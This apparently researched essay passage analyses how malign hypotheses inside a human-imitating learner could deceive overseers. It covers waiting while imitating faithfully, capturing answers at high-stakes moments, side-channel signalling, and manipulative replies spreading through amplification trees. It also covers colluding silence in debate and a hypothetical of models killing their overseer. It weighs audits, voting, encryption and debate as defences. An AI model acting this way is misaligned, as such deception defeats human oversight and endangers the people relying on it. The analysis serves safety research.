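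Christiano estimates that a billion competent malign hypotheses facing a billion queries would do at least as much harm as the billionth-best opportunity allows. This assumes that none of them leaves a better opportunity unused. If the learner chooses its queries at random, the result changes only by a constant factor. With two billion hypotheses, at least one of the two billion best moments has at most a one-half chance of being queried, so the expected harm is at least half of what an attack at the least valuable of those moments would do. Christiano says the argument isn't fully formal. It requires, for instance, that no single hypothesis has much influence over when the learner makes queries.

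This gives a lower bound on the harm, and the bound can be very low. For a budget of 69 and stakes proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the 69th-largest stake is 0.15 percent of the total, while the 69 largest together make up 49 percent.

Cohen expects many malign hypotheses to attack at the best moments. He describes spreading the attacks out as a public good, because it would wear down the human's capacity to answer and so benefit even the hypotheses that contributed nothing. He compares the hypotheses to competing firms, which can cut prices until none of them makes a profit, even though all of them would be better off keeping prices higher.

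Christiano thinks the comparison fails because there are more opportunities than attackers. If there were more countries to sell in than firms, the firms wouldn't all enter the most attractive one, because crowding would make it a worse place to sell. Likewise, a moment when the learner will almost certainly notice the disagreement isn't a good time to attack. Cohen accepts that crowding may be bad for the hypotheses involved, though he isn't sure that it makes discovery more likely. But he argues that a single hypothesis wouldn't care about making the designers' work harder.

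For a low-stakes decomposition, whether malign hypotheses deviate on the same step or on different steps matters least when the possible loss is greatest. If they all deviate on the same step, they capture only one answer between them. When all steps have equal stakes, that reduces the worst loss from 0.69 percent to 0.01 percent, but both are small. If one step holds half the stakes, it reduces the worst loss only from 50.3 percent to 50 percent.

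Hubinger objects that Cohen's argument assumes the hypotheses are bad at coordinating, and he sees no reason why capable planners would be bad at it. Cohen answers that the hypotheses meet only once and can't influence each other. If two of them cooperate, a third that doesn't will gain just as much. In theories of cooperation without communication, agents usually cooperate only with those that would do the same, but here a hypothesis would have to help cooperators and defectors alike. Cohen considers that a bad choice under any decision theory.

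Hubinger replies that it doesn't matter whether cooperation is reasonable, because some possible programs will cooperate anyway. He expects these to outlast the defectors, which expose themselves early. Cohen thinks that programs written specifically to cooperate would be longer than those in which planners arise naturally, and so would have much less prior weight. He also doesn't see how cooperating would give them an advantage, since people who wait for the fruit on public trees to ripen lose it to others who eat it just before it is ripe.

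Hubinger worries most about malign hypotheses that all imitate the human perfectly until the true model has no influence left, then deviate together. Cohen answers that perfect imitation can't push the true model out, because the inverse of its weight doesn't rise in expectation. This also holds for an imitator that uses the full mixture. Accurate prediction leaves R unchanged, so the malign hypotheses can't capture more answers by waiting, though they may reach a task with higher stakes.

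Coordination may matter less than this exchange suggests. A single malign hypothesis with a 100-bit lead can capture about 15 particular answers at 99 percent reliability, so it could easily capture two approvals on its own. Hypotheses with different goals can also make the same first move without any agreement. Another commenter in the thread imagines ten billion models of a human demonstrator, who keeps a hammer ready to smash the machine if it misbehaves. Nearly all the models have goals of their own, and each waits until the demonstrator is distracted enough to be killed. Their plans diverge only after that.

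In that story, the learner keeps asking the demonstrator questions and gets no reply. It eventually discards every model that predicted a reply and concludes that the demonstrator meant to get killed all along. Cohen replies that a cautious enough learner would have kept the true model in its top set, noticed the disagreement and asked in time. An imitator that tolerates captures lacks that protection. The limit of 69 holds only while the engineer's answers keep arriving, so a captured answer that stops them puts every later answer at risk. The designer has to count such an answer as a catastrophe when checking the sets of steps, even if it does no other damage.

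### Harm through side effects of computation

All of this assumes that a hypothesis can affect the world only through the imitator's answers. Kosoy notes in the thread that a malign hypothesis might also attack through the physical side effects of running it, and that Cohen's approach doesn't deal with this. Cohen agrees. A program can influence a computer's power use, heat, radio emissions and running time through the calculations it performs.

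The capture budget would not limit such an attack, because a malign hypothesis could predict the engineer perfectly, lose no weight in any audit and still do harm. A small prior weight would not prevent it either, since an imitator that uses the full mixture has to run even the hypotheses whose weight is too low to affect its answers. A learner that runs only a few leading hypotheses is less exposed.

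In an online discussion, *side channels input versus output*, one participant distinguishes channels that bring information into a computation from channels that carry it out. Spectre, a weakness in processors, lets a program read private data from the system around it. The participant argues that designers can prevent this kind of leak by making the computation strictly deterministic, so that nothing unpredictable from outside can reach it. That would make an attack harder, since a malign hypothesis would have to guess what kind of machine it was running on, but it wouldn't stop information from leaking out.

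The best remedy Kosoy knows of is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it. Only someone with the key can read the result. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* describes how such encryption could confine an untrusted AI. The AI can think and examine the data it receives, but can't interact with its surroundings. It may give the code of one other AI to a tamper-proof arbiter. If the arbiter can certify that the new AI is friendly, it deletes the first AI and lets the new one send out a single message.

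An imitator would need a simpler version, in which each hypothesis runs under encryption and only its prediction comes out. The machine's behavior then can't depend on what the hypothesis is computing, so the hypothesis can't use heat or timing to send signals. For the same reason, the program can't stop early or skip unnecessary work, which makes encrypted computation slow. Its security also rests on unproven assumptions. *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* points out that a proof would require settling whether P equals NP, an open problem in computer science, though researchers generally believe that even quantum-resistant versions are possible.

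Encryption does not protect against captured answers, because someone has to decrypt the prediction to use it. It would just restore the assumption that answers are the only way to do harm.

### Slow harm that nobody recognizes

Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. No single decision could do much damage there, but the situation could still deteriorate gradually if people can't understand what AI systems are doing. So he doesn't claim that low stakes make a situation safe.

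He described a similar picture in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. When he imagines things going wrong, he usually pictures people understanding less and less of what is going on and putting up little resistance, rather than a war between people and machines. He compares their position to that of a very rich person whose instructions to subordinates never seem to achieve anything, and who can't work out whom to hold responsible.

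Malign hypotheses could contribute to this by slightly shifting the probabilities of answers that the engineer gives only some of the time. Cohen suggests that a hypothesis with no chance of a decisive attack might move some probability from one answer the human might give to another that it slightly prefers. For a human whose answers vary, the earlier limit allows about 5,900 changed answers in a million steps. If the harms are equal and add up, that is 0.59 percent of the total. But if each change delays the replacement of a different water main, the delays could leave the whole network too old to repair, and the harm would then be much greater than the sum of the harms from each delay alone.

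The capture budget limits those shifts, but it doesn't limit harm that the engineer would also have caused. Suppose she would approve each delay herself, because each one looks sensible on its own and nobody has asked her about the network as a whole. The imitator then matches her perfectly, so there are no captured answers. Its decisions pass audits, and the pipes keep aging. Amplification could make this worse, because each copy sees only its own question and the replies it receives.

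One commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* thinks amplifying human imitators probably won't work because humans themselves have bad safety properties. Christiano says in the same thread that HCH is probably not aligned, even if an imitator could reproduce it faithfully. By his definition, this is a failure of the objective, which low stakes don't fix. His argument for online training assumes an objective that correctly values each decision, and he expects finding one to be the main remaining difficulty when stakes are low.

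## Keeping one captured answer from controlling the result

In a plain amplification tree, the copy at the top writes the result, so a malign hypothesis that captures that one call controls it. Calls just below the top matter almost as much. In the six-level tree of 1,111,111 calls, each of the ten copies on the second level bases its reply on the work of 111,110 others, so capturing that reply discards all their work.

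A captured answer at the bottom must pass through six copies to reach the top. Suppose each copy accepts a false reply half the time and otherwise notices that something doesn't fit. One captured answer then has a 1.6 percent chance of reaching the top. If 69 captured answers enter at different places and their chances are independent, at least one reaches the top about two times in three. A malign hypothesis could raise these odds by capturing answers where the engineer has nothing to check a reply against.

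A copy that relies on a captured reply may be doing just what the engineer would have done, as with the false safety report at the water-treatment plant. The capture budget doesn't limit such errors.

A captured reply might also contain an argument, a threat or a trick that leads anyone who reads it to sabotage the task and pass the same text on, which is worse than stating a falsehood. The AI safety researcher William Saunders discusses this danger in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. The more copies a task uses, the more likely it is that one of them goes wrong. A corrupted copy can spread the attack down the tree as well as up, because it also writes the questions for the copies below it.

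### Limiting what an answer can carry

One remedy is to make messages too short to contain such an attack. Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer, his word for the human (or copy of the human) who handles a single call. A high-bandwidth overseer has 15 minutes to a day and reads as much as that time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can read only inputs from a fixed, finite set, whether they are the original question or replies from other copies, but it can forward longer material without reading it.

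Saunders reports Christiano's guess that a set of 10^8 possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10^30 probably wouldn't. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, inputs could be about two arbitrary words long in the first case and about seven in the second.

Researchers could try to verify that no input in a small enough set corrupts the human. She could even write down her answer to every input. At ten seconds each, 10^8 answers would take about 139 years of full-time work, which is a lot but conceivable for a large project. Saunders uses the resulting lookup table as a test of the whole approach, arguing that anyone who doubts that many copies of it could do a task together should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

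Christiano's scheme for working this way is meta-execution. Each message contains a little text and some pointers, which are labels for other messages or for copies that can answer questions. The copy at the top of the water-plant tree might see only "What should the town do, given [report]?" It can open the pointer, start a new copy, send that copy a question such as "How many pumps does [report] mention?", or reply and finish. Every look and every message uses one unit of a fixed budget, and a copy that consults another must give it part of its budget. At the end, a program turns the result into an action by asking yes-or-no questions.

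The purpose is security amplification, Christiano's term for making it much harder to find an input that causes the system to behave badly. Developers would train a new imitator on the more secure system and repeat the process. He gives the example of a person who fails badly on seeing the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one copy might handle the word "not" and another "playing", while a third works only with pointers to them, so no copy has to see the whole phrase. Copies can also choose their wording at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to steer them into producing the phrase.

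Christiano later added that meta-execution clearly can't work on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible. He had already raised the difficulty that an argument could wrongly convince people and also look convincing in every summary of how they evaluated it. Breaking the evaluation into smaller pieces would then never expose the mistake.

A commenter on his research plan raised a different problem. A system of copies that can follow pointers and send messages can probably carry out any computation, even if each copy sees very little. An attacker might smuggle in a program that no single copy recognizes, much as some computer attacks assemble harmful behavior from harmless fragments of existing code. The commenter credits Saunders with the point that limiting what each copy sees could make such an attack harder to notice, so the system as a whole may lose some of the security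 that its parts gain.

Short messages make it harder for one captured answer to corrupt the human's judgment elsewhere, but a false answer can still fit in a short message. If the copy at the top has to choose between "repair" and "replace", a malign hypothesis can get the wrong plan chosen by controlling one bit. Malign hypotheses are a weakness of the learning process. Christiano says that security amplification removes only the weaknesses that come from the human, and that designers have to deal separately with those that come from the learning process.

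Short messages make audits quicker. If each five-minute call becomes thirty ten-second calls, the engineer can audit the same share of steps in the same working time. The limit on the number of captured answers doesn't change, but each one now affects a much smaller piece of the work.

Limiting how much each overseer sees makes the system less capable. A translator who sees a whole sentence uses knowledge of the language that they can't fully write down as rules for handling two words at a time. Saunders concludes that humans would have to work out explicitly how to reason, and that a system of low-bandwidth overseers would learn from that rather than really learning to reason from humans.

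Christiano is more hopeful. To test whether narrow views could be enough to recognize a picture, he played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue over what an image shows. One might say it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then defend that with simpler claims about lines and angles, until the dispute comes down to a single pixel the judge may look at. He thinks the honest player can win quite easily. For translation, he accepts that the system would do worse and might have to consult outside human translators.

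### Voting by fixed code

The other remedy is redundancy, where several calls have to be wrong before the result is. Suppose 2,187 calls each answer the same yes-or-no question. A program sorts the answers into groups of three and keeps the majority answer from each group, then repeats this with the 729 results until one answer is left after seven rounds. To change that answer, a malign hypothesis needs two wrong results out of three in the last round, each of which needs two wrong results in the round before, and so on back to at least 2^7, or 128, wrong answers from the original calls. That is more than the expected number of captures, which is at most 69 when R is 2^100 and the engineer reveals every answer, and more than the 110 that an unlucky run might contain.

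All of this depends on the program. If imitator calls compare the answers, capturing the last comparison is enough, and the other 2,187 answers don't matter. Ordinary code can count votes without an imitator, but somebody has to write it in advance and protect it from tampering. Amplification loses some of its flexibility as a result, because a copy of the engineer could have decided for herself how to combine the replies. (If a single vote is all that is needed, one count is better than seven rounds. A malign hypothesis would need 1,094 wrong answers out of 2,187, and 221 calls would be enough to outvote 110 captures.)

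But asking the same question again is a poor defense against a malign hypothesis, because every call uses the same weights. The next table shows the chance of a wrong result with these fixed weights when all malign hypotheses agree on the wrong answer and no other hypothesis gives it.

| Prior ratio R | One random draw | Majority of three draws | Majority of nine draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.03% | 0.000001% |
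| 0.1 | 9% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 97.7% | 99.94% |
| 2^100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Voting favors whichever side already has more weight. It works very well when R is small, which is when the danger is smallest, and increases the danger when R is above one. Voting doesn't help an imitator that always follows its single best hypothesis, whatever the value of R, because all its copies give the same answer.

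Auditing between the repeated calls doesn't make the vote worthwhile, because once the engineer audits any of them, she has answered the question and the vote is unnecessary. If she audits 1 percent of calls, a malign hypothesis has to give 459 wrong answers before its chance of escaping an audit falls to 1 percent. A majority vote would need 917 calls to require that many wrong answers, so it would be easier to ask her once.

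Christiano's reliability amplification, which is meant to offset the build-up of errors in repeated amplification, runs into the same difficulty. It draws three agents at random, lets them talk, has each propose an action, and then holds a vote in which each agent can approve more than one proposal. If an agent is bad with probability ε (here the chance of a bad draw, not the prior weight), the probability that two of the three are bad is only about 3ε². If ε is small enough, it would therefore shrink more in each round of voting than it grows in each round of amplification.

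Christiano sees difficulties even when ε is small. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, the good agents may all propose different things and be unable to recognize each other. If one of three agents is bad and much cleverer than the other two, it may persuade them to choose the one of two proposals that has a flaw they can't see. Discussion also takes time away from the task. But a malign hypothesis with a 100-bit lead undermines the scheme because ε is then close to one. Training three imitators separately would help only if the same malign hypotheses didn't dominate all three.

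### Different questions that constrain one another

Asking different questions whose answers have to fit together can protect the result better than repeating one question. For example, the town might want to know how much water two districts use. One call estimates the first district's use from its water bills, another does the same for the second, and a third estimates the total from a meter at the treatment plant. If only one of the three answers is wrong, the figures don't add up, so a malign hypothesis has to corrupt at least two of them to go unnoticed.

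Four figures in a square, with two row totals, two column totals and a grand total, make nine questions. At least four answers now have to be wrong for an error to go unnoticed, because any row or column that contains one error must contain a second. Each further dimension doubles the number of figures and the number of wrong answers needed, while it triples the number of questions. Seven dimensions take 2,187 questions and require at least 128 wrong answers, the same numbers as in the majority tree, but this arrangement answers 128 questions instead of one.

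The checks reveal that something is wrong but don't always show which answer is wrong, so the engineer has to settle the disagreement. A malign hypothesis can also pass the checks by giving wrong answers that agree with one another, which takes no coordination when one hypothesis controls every call. But it then has to give enough wrong answers for random audits to find one. To catch a set of 128 wrong answers with 99 percent probability, the engineer has to audit about 3.6 percent of the questions, or 79 out of 2,187. Answering the 128 original questions herself would take longer, though not by much. Auditing saves more work as the table grows. With nine figures along each of the seven dimensions, she would need to audit about 360,000 questions to protect 4.8 million figures.

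The totals have to come from separate evidence. If a copy calculates a total from the answers it is supposed to check, a false answer produces a matching false total. Estimates rarely add up exactly, and any margin for honest disagreement also allows small lies. It is unclear how many judgments can be checked against seven independent totals, or even two. A recommendation to repair a plant, for example, has no obvious total to match.

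### Searching with a limited number of lies

Mathematicians have studied how to get a correct result from answers chosen by an adversary. In the Rényi-Ulam game, a questioner tries to find a hidden number by asking yes-or-no questions, and the person answering may lie a limited number of times, not necessarily at random. Most work on the game, including that of Rivest and colleagues in 1980, fixes the number of lies in advance and looks for the fewest questions that always find the hidden number, according to *On an enhancement of RNA probing data using Information Theory* (2019), which uses a version of the game.

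A single captured answer can ruin a binary search, even though a method that asks so few questions seems to suit a capture budget. Suppose an engineer wants to find a leak somewhere in a million sections of pipe. She can find it with 20 honest answers, each of which halves the possibilities. But if the first answer is a lie, she uses the other 19 questions to search the wrong half.

*A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (2007) shows that five more questions are enough to find the right section despite one lie. After the first 20 questions, one section fits if every answer was true, and up to 20 others fit if exactly one answer was a lie. If the first section is correct, a lie could still come at any of the five remaining questions or not at all, which makes six possibilities. Adding the other 20 gives at most 26, and five yes-or-no answers can distinguish 32.

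Finding the right section despite up to 69 lies takes many more questions. Any pattern of up to 69 lies could occur with any section, and no record of answers can be allowed to fit two different sections. Counting the patterns shows that at least 207 questions are necessary. A crude method that works is to repeat each of the 20 questions until one answer has come up 70 times. A false answer can't come up that often, and the search ends after at most 1,469 questions.

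However, the limit of 69 assumes full checking. With 1 percent audits the limit is about 6,900, and the crude method would need about 145,000 calls and 1,450 audits to replace 20 questions that the engineer could answer herself. The capture budget covers the imitator's whole working life, so malign hypotheses could use it all up on one search, and the designer can't know which search to protect. The mathematics allows for an adversary but ignores the effort of answering, including the engineer's answers that keep the number of lies small.

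### Circuits with faulty gates

An amplification tree resembles a logic circuit, in which each gate takes a few inputs and produces one output. In 1956, John von Neumann began the theory of reliable circuits with a model in which gates fail randomly and independently. That model is little help against a malign hypothesis, which can target particular gates. Even with random failures, the circuit's output can't be more reliable than its last gate.

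Kleitman, Leighton and Ma introduced a kind of failure called a short circuit, in which an adversary makes a gate output one of its own inputs instead of the correct result. They showed how to rebuild a circuit so that it survives e short circuits, wherever the adversary places them. The new circuit computes on the order of e copies of the original and takes a majority in a way that also resists errors. Ignoring constants, a circuit of 1,000 gates would need about 70,000 to survive 69 faults, so protecting against a fixed number of faults is practical.

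Kalai, Lewko and Rao (2012), in *Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors*, allow the number of faults to grow with the size of the system. They consider formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one place, as in an amplification tree. They rebuild a formula so that it gives the right result if fewer than a tenth of the gates on every path from an input to the output are faulty. With three-input gates instead of two-input ones, it tolerates up to a sixth. The adversary may choose the faults after seeing the input. Rebuilding the formula increases its size only polynomially.

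An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. To compute "x and y" reliably when a faulty gate may pass on just one of its inputs, we can use a tree of AND gates six levels deep, with 64 inputs at the bottom. The path from the top to each input takes six turns, each left or right. The input is connected to x if most of the turns are left and to y if most are right (ties can go either way). Suppose x is 0, y is 1, and no path contains more than two faulty gates. One path from the top turns left at every working gate and, at each faulty gate, follows the input that the gate passes on. At least four of its six turns are left, so it ends at an x. That 0 travels back up the path to the top, because a working AND gate outputs 0 when either input is 0, and each faulty gate on the path passes on the input that carries the 0.

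Braverman, Efremenko and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Short-Circuit Resilient Formulas*, raise the tolerable share to just under a fifth of the gates on each path and prove that some formulas can't be made to tolerate a fifth without growing exponentially. Kalai and Saxena (2025), in *Polynomial Size, Short-Circuit Resilient Circuits for NC*, extend the result to circuits that reuse intermediate values, provided no path through them is very long. In the restricted case they explain first, the construction keeps a candidate for the next state of the computation and a measure of confidence in it. It moves on only when confidence is high enough, and starts again if confidence falls to zero.

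Imitators break several of the assumptions behind these results. The most important assumption is that a faulty gate can only output one of its inputs, so it still outputs 0 if all its inputs are 0. A captured call can ignore its inputs and output anything. Kalai and Saxena note that an adversary not limited to a gate's inputs could flip the output gate, so no circuit would tolerate even one error.

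A designer could impose the restriction with fixed code that lets each copy choose among the replies it received but not write a new one. If three branches all recommended repair, a captured call at the top could not recommend replacement. This would protect a unanimous result but also prevent a copy from combining three partial reports into a recommendation that none of them contains, which is the main purpose of amplification.

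Even with that restriction, the theorems cover errors in the wrong part of the tree. They assume that the inputs at the bottom are correct and that the gates above them may fail. But if those gates compute only AND and OR, ordinary code can do their work, and the imitator is needed at the bottom, to judge whether a valve is safe or a pump is worn.

Kalai and colleagues count faults along each path, which also fits the capture budget badly. A path through the six-level tree contains only seven calls, so a malign hypothesis with 69 captures could take over a whole path and have 62 left. No formula can tolerate that, because the adversary can then make the output equal to whatever input lies at the end of the path. Lengthening the paths can make the formula enormous. For a formula 20 gates deep, their construction with two-input gates tolerates 69 faulty AND gates and 69 faulty OR gates on every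 path if the new formula is 770 gates deep, and a formula that deep can contain as many as 2^770 gates.

### Arguments between competing systems

The recursive check on primes in *Handling adversarial errors* failed because it chose at random which questions to follow up. In *Handling errors with arguments*, Christiano proposes using a second AI system to decide where a human should look.

One system, Alice, proposes what a robot should do next. Another, Bob, can challenge the proposal. If Bob doesn't, Alice scores 1, Bob scores 0 and the robot goes ahead. If he does, the two argue in front of a human judge, Hugh. The winner scores 1 and the loser scores −1. If Bob wins, they start again with a new proposal. Alice and Bob each optimize only for their own score in the current round.

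Christiano assumes that Alice could always find and defend a good proposal, and that Bob could find a convincing argument against any bad one. He also assumes that each system's regret is at most some number G, where regret is how much more the system would have scored by playing as intended. (Christiano calls this limit R, but it is unrelated to the prior ratio.) Alice could score 1 in every round by making and defending good proposals, so she does score 1 in all but about G rounds. Bob could win a point from every bad proposal, so he can't let many more than G of them pass. The robot therefore takes at most on the order of G bad actions, and Hugh settles at most on the order of G disputes.

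That still permits some bad actions, and one might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Christiano proposes asking Bob about each proposal G times. If Bob stays silent every time about a bad proposal, he misses G chances to score, which would exceed his regret bound. He loses one point for each unjustified challenge, so Hugh still has to hear only roughly G of them.

Christiano justifies this by imagining Bob as many agents, each weighted by how well it has done so far. If G is 20, at least 5 percent of the weight must belong to agents that behave sensibly. The others may be confused or waiting for a chance to do something destructive. Asking Bob 20 times draws 20 agents at random, in proportion to their weights. The chance that at least one is sensible is about 64 percent, and 90 draws would raise it to 99 percent.

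With this picture, the proposal is easy to test on a Bayesian imitator. If R is 2^100 and malign hypotheses have been predicting faithfully, the true model has about one part in 10^30 of the weight, so Bob would need about 10^30 draws to have a good chance of drawing it at least once. Again, preventing every captured answer takes a number of steps that grows with R rather than with its logarithm, but here the steps are computation, not questions for the human.

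The limit of 69 captured answers can't replace G, because it applies only to deviations that someone reveals. If a malign hypothesis controls both Alice and Bob, Alice makes a bad proposal and Bob stays silent. Hugh never learns of it, so the weights don't change however many times Bob is asked. Random audits would supply some of the missing feedback, with the same drawbacks they have elsewhere. Separately trained systems would make such silence less likely if different hypotheses dominated them, but those hypotheses might still prefer a bad action to letting the human stay in control.

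Another weakness, Christiano points out, is that the regret of systems like Alice and Bob generally grows with the square root of the number of rounds. With N decisions and G questions to Bob about each, there are GN rounds. If G equals √(GN), then G equals N, and Hugh is involved in every decision. Christiano thinks features of the problem, such as a clear gap between good plans and dangerous ones, would keep the regret much smaller, but he says that showing this could be a key challenge.

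The judge also has to recognize a good argument. To stop Alice or Bob from manipulating Hugh, Christiano adds two weaker or more restricted systems, Charlie and Denise. Charlie can object that a statement is malicious, and Denise can defend it. Similar systems monitor Charlie and Denise, and so on down to systems simple enough for Hugh to judge without help. In his proof, Christiano ignores the possibility that Charlie and Denise make malicious statements. He expects that including it would complicate the analysis without ruining it. Modern debate protocols also rely on honest arguments being easier to defend than dishonest ones.

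If Alice and Bob work as intended, the method uses a person's time better than random audits do, because Bob is more likely to challenge proposals that he expects to defeat. However, it uses far more computing time. With G at 20, involving Bob in every decision makes the system about 20 times slower. If G were 1,000 and Bob were allowed to add only 1 percent to the computing time, he would have to check each proposal in a hundred-thousandth of the time Alice took to make it.

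Christiano suggests several ways to reduce Bob's work. Bob could ask Alice to explain her reasoning, which might take him less time than working it out himself. He could also check every proposal for irreversible harm but examine its quality only occasionally. The suggestion closest to low-stakes decomposition applies when irreversible harm requires a long series of bad steps. Bob then doesn't need to examine every step, as long as he can interrupt the series in time. If the harm takes 40 bad steps and Bob reliably recognizes a bad one, examining a random 11 percent of steps gives him a 99 percent chance of catching at least one before the series is complete.

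## Whether hard tasks can be split this way

Whether a task has a low-stakes decomposition depends largely on how its parts are combined. Fixed code can add up ten thousand estimates, for example, but it can't decide whether a town should empty a reservoir. The table compares four invented jobs for the town, assuming the imitator does as much of each job as possible.

| Task | Largest stake after splitting | Effect of splitting |
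|---|---|---|
| An average of many small judgments | Choosing what to average | Lowers the stake of each judgment |
| A proof that fixed code can check | Stating what the proof should show | Moves the stake from the proof to the statement |
| A long research plan | Early choices and the final synthesis | Moves the stake, often without lowering it |
| A single irreversible decision | The decision itself | Leaves the stake where it was |

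### Averages and proofs

Splitting works very well if the town wants the average condition of its 10,000 sections of pipe, each scored from 0 to 100. A separate call scores each section, and fixed code takes the average. A captured score can move the average by at most 0.01 points, so 69 captured scores can move it by at most 0.69.

Splitting the task this way works less well if the town acts on a threshold. Suppose the town will dig up the whole network if the average score falls below 40, and the true average is 40.1. An attacker has to lower the total by just over 1,000 points. Each captured answer can lower a score of 40 to 0, so about 25 are enough.

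The choice of what to score has the highest remaining stakes. A captured call that left out the oldest districts could shift the average more than all 69 captured scores combined. But that choice comes up only once, so the engineer can make it herself.

A proof is different because a program can reject wrong answers. Suppose the town wants a guarantee that the software controlling two sluice gates never opens both at once. The imitator looks for a formal proof, and a small program checks every line against the rules of logic. Even if malign hypotheses control all 100,000 lines, they can at worst waste time or prevent the imitator from finding a proof.

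The danger moves to the statement being proved. If a captured answer translates "never" as "not in the first minute after starting", a valid proof of the wrong statement will pass the check. But the statement may be only twenty lines long, so the engineer can read it carefully. She also has to trust the checking program and the mathematical description of the gates.

### Research plans and irreversible decisions

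Suppose the town wants to know why a new pipe coating fails after a few years, and the investigation involves 1,000 questions. An early question is whether the cause is corrosion or poor bonding. If a captured answer gives the wrong cause, the rest of the investigation will address the wrong problem, even if every later answer is exactly what the engineer would have said. Splitting the later work more finely doesn't lower the stake of that early answer.

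*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of splitting tax decisions among language models, describes the same dependence. A wrong classification at the start can bias the reasoning about jurisdiction, tax rate and exemptions. Overall accuracy can therefore be higher than the product of the steps' accuracies, if errors cluster on the same hard cases, or lower, if handing work from one step to the next introduces new errors.

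The town could pursue both explanations and compare the results. But ten such two-way choices produce 1,024 versions of the plan, and choosing among them requires a further step. A field test of the coating could show which explanation is right without relying on the imitator, but only years later.

Uneven stakes are much less of a problem if the designer can tell in advance which steps matter most. The engineer can answer the most important questions herself before anyone acts, and audit each of the others with a probability proportional to its stake. Let λ be the stake above which she answers herself, so that a step with a smaller stake s has an audit probability of s/λ. The earlier argument about random audits still works when the audit rate varies from step to step. If harms add up, it gives

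expected harm ≤ λ · ln(1 + R)

If a task has 10,000 steps with stakes proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and λ is 0.01 percent of the total harm, the engineer gives about 3,350 answers. The expected loss is then at most 0.69 percent of the total harm when R is 2^100. The limit was 39.5 percent for the same task when she revealed all 10,000 answers, but only after the imitator had acted. Most of the improvement comes from her answering the 1,021 highest-stakes questions before the imitator acts.

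Research is hard to split into low-stakes steps because people often learn only afterwards which step was important. A routine measurement may turn out to have set the direction of the whole project.

When a decision is irreversible, the step that matters most is obvious. Suppose a dam may be failing, and the town has to decide whether to empty the reservoir, which would flood a village. A tree can divide the evidence among thousands of calls, but the top call still gives the answer. The engineer can take over the top call by writing that one answer herself, although captured reports from lower calls may still mislead her.

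Alternatively, fixed code could decide by counting many separate judgments. Suppose the result is reversed only if at least 10 percent of the judgments are wrong. With R at 2^100, the limit on expected captures falls to 10 percent of the judgments once the engineer has audited about 690 of them. To guarantee at most a one-in-ten chance of reversal, she needs about 6,900 audits, which would take 575 hours. If the dam is failing, she may not have that much time. The judgments also can't all rely on a single report about the dam's foundations.

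### A million moves without an error

Dividing thought into small, separate pieces is often called factored cognition. Ought, a nonprofit research organization, tried it with people in the late 2010s. In one series of trials, programmers took short turns at a problem, each continuing from what the previous ones had left. The trials mainly tested whether people could make progress when nobody worked on the problem for long. Language models have since made it possible to test far longer chains of steps.

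The longest test of this kind of splitting used Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had gpt-4.1-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, choose each move in a separate call. Each prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The system discarded replies that were too long or had the wrong format, and counted each remaining reply as a vote. It repeated each step until one answer had three more votes than any other, and it completed the puzzle without an error.

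Their analysis explains why such a small lead was enough. If a call is right with probability p, errors are independent and all wrong votes go to one alternative, then the chance of getting all s steps right with a lead of k votes is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With one error in a thousand calls, requiring a lead of one vote gives practically no chance of finishing. A lead of two gives about a 35 percent chance, and a lead of three gives a 99.9 percent chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

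The errors were not quite independent. In a preliminary test, two runs on the same 10,000 sampled steps had no errors in common. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independence would predict, at least before the system discarded suspicious replies. One step took 18 votes. In both of the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print from that step, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

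This result differs from a low-stakes decomposition because the whole task is at stake in each of the million steps. Each call passes on its version of the position, so a wrong position misleads every later call. Voting made errors extremely rare but did not make them harmless, and a malign hypothesis that could control the outcome of one vote could spoil the solution. In practice, the town could avoid this danger with a short program that checks every move, because the puzzle, like a proof, is easy to check.

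The experiment's prompt also supplied the strategy, so the model didn't have to do the hardest part of most research, finding one. Meyerson and colleagues describe this as testing execution rather than insight. In a smaller test on multiplication, they had the model propose ways to split each problem and vote on them. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every five-digit pair in the test and 95 percent of the six-digit pairs.

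Proponents of decomposition expect small steps to be safer because each call receives little information about the world, people can audit it more easily, and separate agents have less chance to collude. Limited information does make it harder for a malign hypothesis to identify which questions matter. But if the same hypothesis dominates every call, it can coordinate its answers without any communication between calls.

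### When votes agree on the wrong answer

A follow-up experiment showed that voting can fail on far shorter tasks, even without an adversary. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which equal numbers of red and blue checkers must swap sides by sliding and jumping along a row. With 12 checkers of each color, the solution takes only 168 moves. Using one call per move and the same three-vote lead, the model solved 76 percent of puzzles with 11 checkers of each color but only 16 percent with 12.

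The model made hardly any errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. It often miscounted long rows of identical checkers, and adding votes made the same wrong answer more likely to win. In Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, by contrast, its error rate never exceeded 8 percent on any step. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also attributes failures on a version of that puzzle to an accumulation of small random errors, which voting corrects best.

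Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is to look ahead. Their system first samples the next move from the model several times. If the answers differ, it generates sequences of eight moves, some starting from the previous position, and discards any that contradict the moves already made. It then chooses the current move by a vote among the remaining sequences. This raised the success rate from 76 to 100 percent with 11 checkers of each color and from 16 to 56 percent with 12, but required generating about four times as much text.

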